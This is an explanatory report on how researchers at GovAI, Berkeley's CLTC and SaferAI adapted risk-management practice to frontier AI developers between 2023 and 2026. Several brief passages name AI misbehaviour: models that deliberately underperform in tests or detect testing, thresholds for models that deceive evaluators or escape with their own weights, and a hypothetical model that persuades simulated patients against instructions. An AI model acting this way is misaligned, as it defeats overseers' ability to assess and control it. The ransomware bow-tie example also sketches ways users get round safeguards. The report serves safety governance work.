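# The risk-management research community around frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

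## What is risk management, and what did AI developers have instead in 2023?

Risk management is the process of finding out how an organisation's activities could cause harm, deciding how much of that harm to accept, and reducing the rest. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have practised it for decades, largely under regulators' rules. The developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) began to publish policies for doing something similar only in September 2023. Since then, a small group of researchers has argued that these policies omit things older industries treat as basic, and has tried to supply them.

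Three organisations are central to this work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank whose researchers study what AI companies could adopt from other safety-critical industries. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, whose researchers adapted the US government's general AI risk framework to large language models. SaferAI is a French nonprofit that designs risk-management methods for AI developers and examines the policies they publish.

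### The steps of risk management

Suppose a town is about to open a public swimming pool. In the planning step, the council decides what its risk management will cover (the water and the changing rooms, say, but not the car park), what it wants to achieve, and how much risk it will accept. In the identification step that follows, the staff list what could go wrong. A child could fall in at the deep end, or two cleaning chemicals could mix and give off gas. A good list also includes unintended uses, such as teenagers climbing the fence at night.

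In the analysis step, the staff estimate how likely each event is and how bad it would be, perhaps using accident records from other pools. In the evaluation step, they compare those estimates with the limit set during planning. If a risk is too high, they move to mitigation, which might mean hiring a lifeguard, raising the fence or storing the chemicals in separate cupboards. They then estimate the remaining risk, called the residual risk, and repeat the process until it falls within the limit. Governance applies throughout. A named person is responsible for each risk, someone who does not report to the pool manager checks that the lifeguards turn up, and the council receives bad news as well as good.

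Setting the limit before measuring the risk matters because a manager who has already sold the season tickets will be inclined to accept whatever risk the staff measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a GovAI paper (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), makes this argument about AI companies, which have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight.

The five steps come from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey whose many authors include people from SaferAI and CLTC. Other writers merge or split steps and arrive at four. The survey takes its sequence from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard, and much of its content from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission.

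ISO 31000 and Guide 51 define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whether good or bad, so the pool's risks include both a rainy summer with poor ticket sales and an unexpectedly hot one. Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under ISO 31000, the town can "treat" the risk of a drowning by buying liability insurance, which protects its budget but not swimmers. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such measures and count only those that make harm less likely or less severe. Koessler and colleagues also use the safety definition and set aside risks to the company itself.

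### A limit with a number in it

The risk limit that AI researchers cite most readily comes from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under its 1988 circular on aircraft system design, *AC 25.1309-1A*, catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". According to Koessler and colleagues, this means that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

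The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the figure is calculated. The target for the whole aircraft is less than one accident caused by its systems in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 distinct failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

So the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition separately. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it more loosely, as a limit on catastrophic accidents, and converts it to one event in 114,155 years of continuous flying. By the federation's arithmetic, that figure is right for a single failure condition, but the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is closer to one event in 1,140 years. The error barely affects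 the paper's point that a numerical limit exists and that Boeing or Airbus doesn't get to choose it. The FAA still sets the requirements, and its final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended its regulations to standardise how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems.

A risk threshold, which SaferAI calls risk tolerance, is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Some industries use two thresholds. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

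### The first safety frameworks

AI developers had no such number in 2023, partly because of the technology itself. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit that general progress was predictable, but that nobody could tell when a model would acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously sprout a rocket booster (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). The answer, which he credited to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, was to decide in advance what to do if a dangerous skill appeared. He called this an "if-then structure".

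Policies built this way have many names, but the general term is "safety framework". A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models.

Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised that before it trained such a model, its security would be good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model. Before release, world-class experts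 would have to try to get help with catastrophic misuse from the model and fail. Anthropic would pause if these measures were not ready.

Anthropic needed to detect that a model was approaching the threshold before the model crossed it. It would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for better techniques. It would also test them every three months. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, with a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Because this margin was wider than the fourfold interval between tests, a model should not be able to go from harmless to dangerous without a test in between.

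OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It graded each model's risk from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those at "high" or below.

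Google DeepMind was the third developer to publish a framework, in May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching them. The planned response was looser than Anthropic's. A model that set off the warning would trigger a mitigation plan that weighed benefits against risks. The company called the framework exploratory.

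### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All three documents set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. For biological weapons, one of OpenAI's tests for "high" was whether a model gave anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, meaningfully improved help in creating a threat. A risk threshold instead sets the most risk a company will accept. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. If the company had written that figure down beforehand as its limit, it would have had a risk threshold.

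A developer can investigate the first question with experiments, for instance by giving some biology students the model and others only a search engine, then comparing the results. The second question depends on how many people want such a weapon, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared, none of which can be measured by testing the model. The risk can therefore be small in one year and large in another, even if the test score is the same.

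OpenAI called its levels "risk" levels, but Koessler and colleagues classify them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what the model can do. Both Anthropic and OpenAI specified the severity part of a risk threshold but not the probability. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI used a similar definition.

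*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the developers' case for setting thresholds on capabilities rather than numerical limits on risk. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have accident data and the ways a system can fail are well understood. AI has little historical data and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. The forum concedes that capabilities are an indirect proxy for risk, but says developers can measure them.

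Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and add that a hard limit would tempt companies to produce low ones. But they still think companies need a limit. Without one, nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is in the right place, and the thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological weapons may allow very different amounts of harm. A threshold based only on whether harm is possible can also be too strict, since an attacker may face other obstacles. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This modest proposal largely survives the forum's objection, because a rough estimate can help set a capability threshold even when it is too unreliable to decide whether to release a model.

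### What the researchers found missing

Campos and colleagues list the absence of a stated limit as the first deficiency. They worry that as models improve and safeguards fall behind, risk can rise a little with each release without any rule being broken. Koessler and colleagues found one near-exception. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to proceed with a materially risky application only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, which they considered a very vague risk threshold. Both groups think regulators should ultimately set the limit, as they do in aviation. Until then, SaferAI's researchers want developers to state their own, because a company that chooses its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, and outsiders cannot see what that level is.

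Campos and colleagues also found no systematic search for unknown risks. They ask for open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. Their example is the growth in how much text a model can take in at once. A risk assessment might consider only what a model learned about biology in training and miss that a user can now give it the relevant papers. The 2023 documents support this criticism of Anthropic, which built its tests around two sources of catastrophe it had already named. The criticism is somewhat harsh on OpenAI, which promised a continual process for finding "unknown unknowns" and gave them their own row in its scorecard, though its method was limited mostly to following new research and watching for misuse.

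SaferAI's framework calls for an audit function inside the company that is independent and shielded from peer pressure, so that it can challenge decisions. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. But the officer was also responsible for carrying out the policy, and so would be reporting on their own work. At OpenAI, the chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group, was the default decision-maker, and could act without the group, though the board could reverse a decision. OpenAI also promised audits by independent third parties, but these would cover its test results and safeguards, not how it made decisions.

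### Safety frameworks in 2026

Safety frameworks are now common. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and twelve published or updated theirs in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026). Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. A minority cover other risks too. Nvidia's, for example, includes unlawful discrimination at scale. The thresholds vary widely. xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks, while Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harm in context, which is closer to how Guide 51 defines risk.

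In 2025 the if-then logic led several developers to apply stronger safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold. The vocabulary of developers' policies has also moved towards that of older industries. Google DeepMind (2025) added systematic risk identification and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to the description of its process, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promises measures that will keep risks "below acceptable levels".

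Even so, Bengio and colleagues report that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, which are used in aviation and nuclear power, and do not fully align with international risk-management standards. There is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. These findings closely match the researchers' complaints but are not wholly independent of them, since a SaferAI researcher was one of the report's chapter leads and a GovAI researcher was in its writing group. However, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the text, and several of the developers reviewed it. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence either way on whether the frameworks reduce risk. Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standardised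 external audits.

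## What did GovAI borrow from other industries?

GovAI's researchers began with how companies assign responsibility for risk. In December 2022, nine months before the first safety framework, Schuett (2022) pointed out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that it is not always clear whether an AI company's engineers, lawyers or governance team are responsible for managing its risks. He proposed that AI companies copy a model that banks already used to divide up this work.

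### Three lines of defence

In this model, the first line of defence is the people who make the product and manage the risks it creates. The second line is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help the builders and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, a unit that is independent of the company's managers and tells the board whether risk management works.

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its new model can help with cyberattacks. The research lead runs the tests and addresses any problems they reveal. The risk team asks why all the tests were in English. Some months later, an internal auditor checks whether anyone acted on that question. If nobody did, the auditor, who has no stake in the model's release, tells the board.

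In Schuett's version for AI companies, each research lead is responsible for the risks of their own project, and one executive, such as the chief scientific officer, is responsible for the risks of all projects. A chief risk officer leads the second line. Schuett was wary of giving second-line work to a company's existing safety and ethics teams, which rarely think of risk management as their job.

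Widespread failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the model became popular afterwards. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett looked for evidence that the model reduces risk but found no good studies. He counted the scandals and crises it had failed to prevent as only weak evidence against it, because the companies involved may have applied it badly.

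Critics had already described how the model fails in banks. The first line is rewarded more for profit than for caution. The second line is too close to the first, often lacks the skill to challenge it, and sees only what the first line chooses to show it. When several people are responsible for a risk, each may assume another is dealing with it. Schuett thought companies could address these problems when they set the model up, but acknowledged that his case for the model rested on plausibility. Internal audit on its own has somewhat better support, since several studies link it to stronger internal controls and fraud prevention.

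### The case for internal audit

In May 2023 Schuett returned to the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). The paper starts from the problem that most directors are part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. A chief risk officer can tell directors how high the risk is, and a chief audit executive, who reports to the board and not to management, can tell them how far to trust that assessment.

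A developer may never have tested for some dangerous ability, or its laboratory tests may be poor predictors of how the model behaves in the real world. The people who run the tests are often the people who built the model and want to release it. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of the results. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Schuett argues that a pause is so expensive that staff have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Employees with concerns could also go to the auditors, although he concedes that handling whistleblowers is not a typical part of an auditor's job.

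A later revision of the paper uses OpenAI as a cautionary example. The directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett claims only that a gap between what executives and directors know can have very large consequences, not that internal audit would have changed what happened.

Schuett admits three limits of internal audit. First, it slows companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and an auditor who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. Second, managers can find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors and testers, an idea that GovAI developed in its 2026 work on embedded assessments. Third, internal audit depends on able staff,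 and few people know both auditing and AI. He suggests that companies hire auditors and AI experts and train each group in the other's field.

Schuett's claim that no frontier developer seems to have an internal audit function is a little too strong. His own 2022 paper reports that the big technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, have internal auditors, though they often neglect AI's risks to society. Google DeepMind's problem would then be what those auditors cover, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to set up an internal audit function.

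### How to build one

Neither paper explains how to set up such a unit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues at Arcadia Impact, a London organisation separate from GovAI, tried to do so in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). They framed the task as four choices.

A company can have auditors examine the model itself, for instance whether its filters block harmful answers. They can also examine the systems around it, such as access controls and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or how the company makes decisions, including who can stop a release. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing new ways around its safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and their findings last longer, but a company can do well on them while its technical controls fail. In 2017, the credit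 agency Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers got in.

The company must also decide who does the work. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, while only employees handle the most sensitive material. This would ease the shortage of qualified people. It would do less to prevent capture, because the chief audit executive controls what the outsiders see and is therefore the obvious person for managers to pressure.

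The professional norm is to audit high-risk areas about once a year. That may be too slow for a company such as Anthropic, which had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for decision-making, add reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and monitor some technical controls automatically.

The last choice is how much the auditors may see. Auditors who see only policies and procedures can confirm that a rule exists but not that anyone follows it. At Boeing, audits related to the 737 MAX found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. But the most useful evidence can also be the most dangerous to share, since a leak of model weights could be catastrophic. One compromise is to restrict access, as OpenAI did when it let the research organisation Apollo Research see the internal reasoning of two models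 for a limited time and at a limited rate. Gomez and colleagues say that if a company refuses access, its auditors should state plainly that they can offer only limited assurance.

### What experts agreed to

GovAI also tried to find out which practices people in the field would support. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023, to which 51 of the 92 experts invited replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.

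All 50 statements had a positive average score, and a majority of respondents agreed with 49 of them. Agreement reached 98% for seven practices, including risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits, and external red teaming. The least popular idea, that a company should notify its competitors before releasing a powerful model, averaged 0.4.

Support was weaker for the practices that GovAI had taken from other industries. Risk assessment before release averaged 1.9, but a chief risk officer and a board risk committee each averaged 1.4, and internal audit 1.3. The statement that companies should adopt a general risk-management framework, such as ISO 31000, averaged 1.0, and a quarter of respondents answered that they didn't know. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many had never come across such frameworks, and say their survey should have described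 the idea more clearly. The survey is good evidence that the field wanted companies to test their models, but weaker evidence that it wanted them to adopt governance practices from industries such as banking.

About half of the survey's respondents worked at AI companies, and of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind. Schuett and colleagues say their choice of experts was probably biased towards people they knew, and leaned heavily towards specialists in AGI safety and governance. They suggest that later surveys include people from aviation and nuclear power, who would have been useful in this one because the project was about learning from those industries.

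Company staff agreed with the statements more, on average, than academics or people at nonprofits. Schuett and colleagues think this suggests that people closer to the technology are more in favour of the practices. But they had drawn some of the statements from what the companies already did or planned, so staff were partly approving their own employers' policies. Company staff agreed less than others with some of the more demanding statements. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and everyone else averaged 1.9. On notifying a government before release, they averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 25 people from companies and 13 from academia, only a very large difference would have been.

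The wording made agreement easy. A respondent could support third-party audits without saying whether the auditor should be able to block a release, who should pay, or whether audits should begin now or in five years. Respondents also didn't have to rank the practices or give one up to get another. Schuett and colleagues admit that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, but defend it as a way to find common ground before working out the details. The results are useful for that purpose, but the 98% figure is weak evidence of how many experts would support any particular audit rule.

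### Ten techniques

Almost everyone in the survey wanted companies to assess a model's risks before releasing it. Two months later, in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) described how companies might do this. They began with IEC 31010, an international standard that lists common risk assessment techniques, and then looked for more in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100, although most of the popular ones were already in the standard.

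They then cut the list to ten techniques. They dropped those that apply only to business risks or neglect rare disasters, and many designed for hardware failures. They also dropped methods for keeping staff reliable at routine tasks, because no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe at the time. They advised companies to reconsider this if employees began to oversee dangerous AI systems. Among the rest, they preferred techniques that handle complicated interactions, combine the views of different experts and are forward-looking.

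| Technique | What the company does | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorts risks into categories, which helps to reveal gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Asks experts for estimates, shows them the group's answers and reasons, and lets them revise | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrix | Places each risk on a grid of likelihood and severity | Strongly recommended |
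| Scenario analysis | Imagines several futures and looks for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Works back from a bad event to its causes by repeatedly asking why | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draws how events affect one another, including feedback loops | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Draws an event's causes and consequences, with safeguards against each | Recommended |
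| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how each event would change the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Looks for ways that controls over a complex system could fail to have their intended effect | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Has staff answer set questions before common decisions | Encouraged |

Koessler and Schuett describe well-known weaknesses of the strongly recommended techniques. A taxonomy will probably miss something, so they want companies to keep at least two. The Delphi technique usually beats a simple average of opinions or an unstructured meeting, but mainly for known quantities and short-term forecasts. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, about the mental health profession in the United States. The experts in that study correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen over 30 years, but a catastrophe that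 has never happened is harder to forecast.

The result of a risk matrix depends on how finely a company divides its risks. If it lists "attack with a biological weapon" as one risk, that risk may fall in a square that requires action. If it lists attacks with 20 different pathogens separately, each one is less likely, and all 20 may fall in squares that require no action. Koessler and Schuett therefore ask companies to describe all their risks at a similar level of detail.

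### A bow tie for a misuse risk

Bow tie analysis is named after the shape of its diagram. The bad event is the knot in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Koessler and Schuett sketch one for users who get around a model's usage limits. In the fuller example below, which uses invented details, a criminal gets a chatbot to write working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

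Each cause on the left has a safeguard meant to prevent it. The criminal might pose as a security researcher, so the company checks people's identities before unlocking security features. They might split the job into harmless-looking pieces, so the company runs its filter over whole conversations, not just single messages. Or they might steal a verified researcher's account, so the company requires a second login step.

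On the right, the safeguards limit the damage. The criminal might use the program against a hospital, so staff watch for suspicious activity and suspend the criminal's account. The criminal might also sell the program to others, so the company sends a description of it to antivirus firms. A more detailed diagram also shows what could weaken the safeguards. For example, the filter might work badly in languages the company seldom tests, and the remedy is to test in those languages regularly.

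The finished diagram shows that only one safeguard stands between the criminal and a stolen account. It is harder to see from the diagram that the same theft also weakens a safeguard on the other side, because staff expect a security researcher to ask about ransomware and may not find the activity suspicious. Koessler and Schuett warn that a bow tie treats each chain of events separately and ignores interactions between them. They add that companies must protect some of these diagrams carefully, since a map of the safeguards would also help an attacker.

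Koessler and Schuett say repeatedly that the ten techniques will not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. Companies also need tests of what a model can do, which the review left out because it covered only general methods. The techniques mostly organise what people already know or believe, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from. They can also create a false sense of security when untrained people use them. Even after a good assessment, a company can release the model regardless of the findings. Koessler and Schuett expect that acting on an assessment may be harder and more expensive than carrying one out.

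### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

A bow tie diagram can show where safeguards are missing, but not how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and Schuett left that question open, and Koessler and colleagues took it up in June 2024. They recommended setting risk thresholds before estimating risk, on the premise that a limit chosen afterward is too easy to adjust to fit the estimates. Those thresholds would help set capability thresholds, which would be the main basis for decisions, on the premise that tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

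A risk model links the two kinds of threshold by describing, step by step, how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. In a made-up example, a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Its experts estimate that ten groups a year will attempt one with the model's help, and that each would have a one in 10,000 chance of success without it. If the model doubles that chance, it adds one in 10,000 for each of the ten groups, or 0.1 percentage points in total. The company should therefore set the capability threshold at the level of ability that would double a group's chance of success.

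The answer depends on safeguards and on the estimates used. If safeguards stopped nine of the ten groups from using the model, the model could raise the remaining group's chance to 11 in 10,000 before the company reached the same limit. With 50 groups instead of ten and no safeguards, the company would reach its limit when the model raised each group's chance by only a fifth. Nobody knows the number of groups with any precision, so Koessler and colleagues want the calculation to inform the capability threshold but not determine it.

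That caution gives companies back some of the discretion that a limit set in advance was supposed to remove. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the model's abilities bring large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A company under commercial pressure will usually be able to find such a reason. Their proposed checks on low estimates would help a little. A company could ask different experts about each step towards a biological weapon, so that none of them decides the final estimate, and regulators could examine the company's reasoning through a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

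Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that a supplier can't foresee all the consequences or take responsibility for them. Koessler and colleagues accept this and respond by narrowing what a threshold covers. It might apply only to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company further down the chain can be held responsible. That would exclude job losses caused by AI, for example.

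The scope also affects how strict the limit should be. American regulators once set separate limits of about 30 in a million each for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. The period over which risk is measured matters too. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year. A 12-month period would suit an AI company's business cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

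Other industries are less useful for deciding how much risk to accept. Many regulators accept a one in a million yearly risk of death for an individual. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances to one in 100 billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI company could cite precedents for very different thresholds. The alternative is to weigh costs against benefits, as maritime regulators have done using company revenue to measure benefits. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific discoveries.

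The older industries' limits also do not settle how to measure the risk that a model adds. Koessler and colleagues would usually limit this added risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, so a company must choose a baseline to measure it against. If the company assumes that competitors will soon release equally dangerous models, its own contribution looks small, and every company can use the same reasoning to justify being reckless.

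## What did Berkeley's researchers add to existing standards?

CLTC's researchers at Berkeley started with an existing US government framework for AI, whereas GovAI drew on risk management at banks and power plants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI, from spam filters to large language models. The Berkeley team adapted it for developers of general-purpose models, then worked on the limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

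### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a bank wants software that screens loan applications. Under Govern, it chooses and trains the people responsible for the software's risks. Under Map, it writes down what the software is for, whom it could harm and how much risk the bank will tolerate, then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the software for accuracy and bias, before launch and regularly afterwards, with help from people who did not build it. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and it makes sure someone can switch the software off.

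Each function contains numbered outcomes. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST does not say what the tolerance should be, and organisations may choose which outcomes to work on.

The bank can follow these steps because it knows what its software is for. The developer of a large language model has a harder job because one customer may use the model to screen loans, another to write code, and a third to try to plan an attack. The model may also have abilities that nobody intended. Every product that relies on the model may share its flaws, and the companies selling those products may be poorly equipped to find them. NIST allows for such cases through "profiles", which adapt the framework to a particular technology or setting.

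### The Berkeley profile

CLTC published its profile in November 2023. More than 100 people from industry, government, academia and civil society contributed to it, according to *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023). Version 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025. It includes more on models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that can detect when they are being tested.

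The profile goes through NIST's outcomes and adds advice for developers of general-purpose models, with nine steps as the minimum. Under the profile, developers should identify foreseeable uses and misuses, and assess separately whether the model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by failing in the same way in many critical services at once. They should set limits on risk, use red teams to look for dangerous abilities, and keep track of risks they cannot yet measure. They should also introduce safeguards throughout the model's life, report the risks to regulators, customers and others, and review all these steps before each major investment or release.

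The remaining step divides responsibility between companies. Each should take on the tasks where it has enough information and ability to act usefully, or substantially more of both than the others have. The model's developer would therefore test whether the model can help someone make a weapon, and the bank would test whether its loan software discriminates.

The profile adds a lot to Map 1.5, NIST's sentence about risk tolerance. Barrett and colleagues say the developer must write a policy, which should rule out models with a substantial probability of causing severe harm that the developer cannot adequately prevent. The limit should reflect what society considers unacceptable, as well as what the company is willing to risk. For frontier models, the developer should consider leaving a margin between that limit and the worst failure it thinks plausible. Barrett and colleagues suggest, for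 example, refusing to build or release AI agents that can manipulate people into serious harm if there is a substantial chance that the agents will not follow human intentions.

Suppose a developer with this policy plans to let anyone download its new model. Its red team finds that the model can persuade simulated patients to stop taking their medicine, and sometimes does so against instructions. The policy forbids release, so the developer retrains the model and the red team tries again. Even if the second test goes well, the profile advises the developer to first release a version it can withdraw, and to publish the weights, which it cannot take back, only after enough time has passed without substantial harm.

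This is much more specific than NIST's sentence, but it still depends on how developers interpret "substantial". If a model misbehaved in one run out of 500, one developer might stop and another might go ahead, and both could say they had followed the profile.

### Testing the profile on released models

The Berkeley team applied the first version to four models already on the market: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. For each model, they rated the developer's fulfillment of each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" where they found too little information. For version 1.1, they tested newer models.

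Barrett and colleagues claim only that the exercise can help illustrate what the steps mean for real systems. They applied the guidance to finished models, whereas a developer would use it during development. They also used only public information, so a company that tested its model carefully but published little could get a worse rating than one that did less but wrote about it. The exercise also cannot show whether following the profile makes a model safer, because none of the ratings measured harm.

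### Which risks are intolerable?

In November 2024, the team published a working paper on where to set thresholds for "intolerable" risks. In Seoul that May, companies had promised to produce safety frameworks and define these thresholds. The paper dealt only with AI abilities that malicious people could exploit. After a workshop in December, the team decided that this was too narrow, because they had come to think that the most likely harms would build up gradually as AI spread through important services.

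The revised paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), defines a risk as intolerable if it could seriously endanger the public, violate human rights, deepen inequality, damage the economy or cause "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The cause could be deliberate misuse, a malfunction or a chain of unintended events. The definition doesn't specify how much harm is too much, but the paper recommends thresholds in eight categories.

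| Risk category | A model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It gives substantially more help with malicious use than existing sources, such as the internet and technical manuals |
| Cyberattacks | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences improve, or opens up new targets |
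| Autonomy | It can copy itself or escape with its own weights, carry out open-ended work that helps improve AI models, substantially speed up AI research, or help develop lethal autonomous weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It outdoes existing methods of fraud, or produces misinformation that causes immediate, severe harm |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
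| Toxicity | It produces illegal toxic content on request, or its output has strong links to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | It exceeds industry limits on bias and produces substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace many jobs without adequate support, leaving large groups with no means to subsist |

These thresholds are not equally suited to the paper's aim of preventing harm in advance. A developer can test for help with weapons before release, but nobody can link a model's output to large-scale violence until the violence has happened. The toxicity threshold is also very strict if taken literally. Raman and colleagues say that users can trivially get around virtually all safeguards, so most capable models would probably produce some illegal content for a determined user.

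The paper recommends safety margins. Developers should set limits at a "substantial" increase in danger, before it becomes "severe". For a model that anyone can download, they might set the limit halfway to the ability of a human expert. Some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, since users can remove them. Developers should also account for uncertainty in their tests. If a trial suggests that a model improves attack plans by 20 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30, a developer with a limit of 25 should run a larger trial, because the limit falls within that range.

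Raman and colleagues also address a problem that GovAI's researchers found with measuring added risk: every company can point to its competitors' models. They accept that comparing a model with its competitors can be useful, but want developers to compare it with web searches and textbooks as well. Otherwise, each release would make the next one look harmless. This danger is greatest with downloadable models, which stay in circulation permanently.

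### The weapons threshold in full

The paper sets out numerical limits for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers would run an "uplift study", in which some participants plan a mock attack with the model and the internet, and others with the internet alone. Experts then grade the plans. The model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does any of the following that applies to the testers' way of grading:

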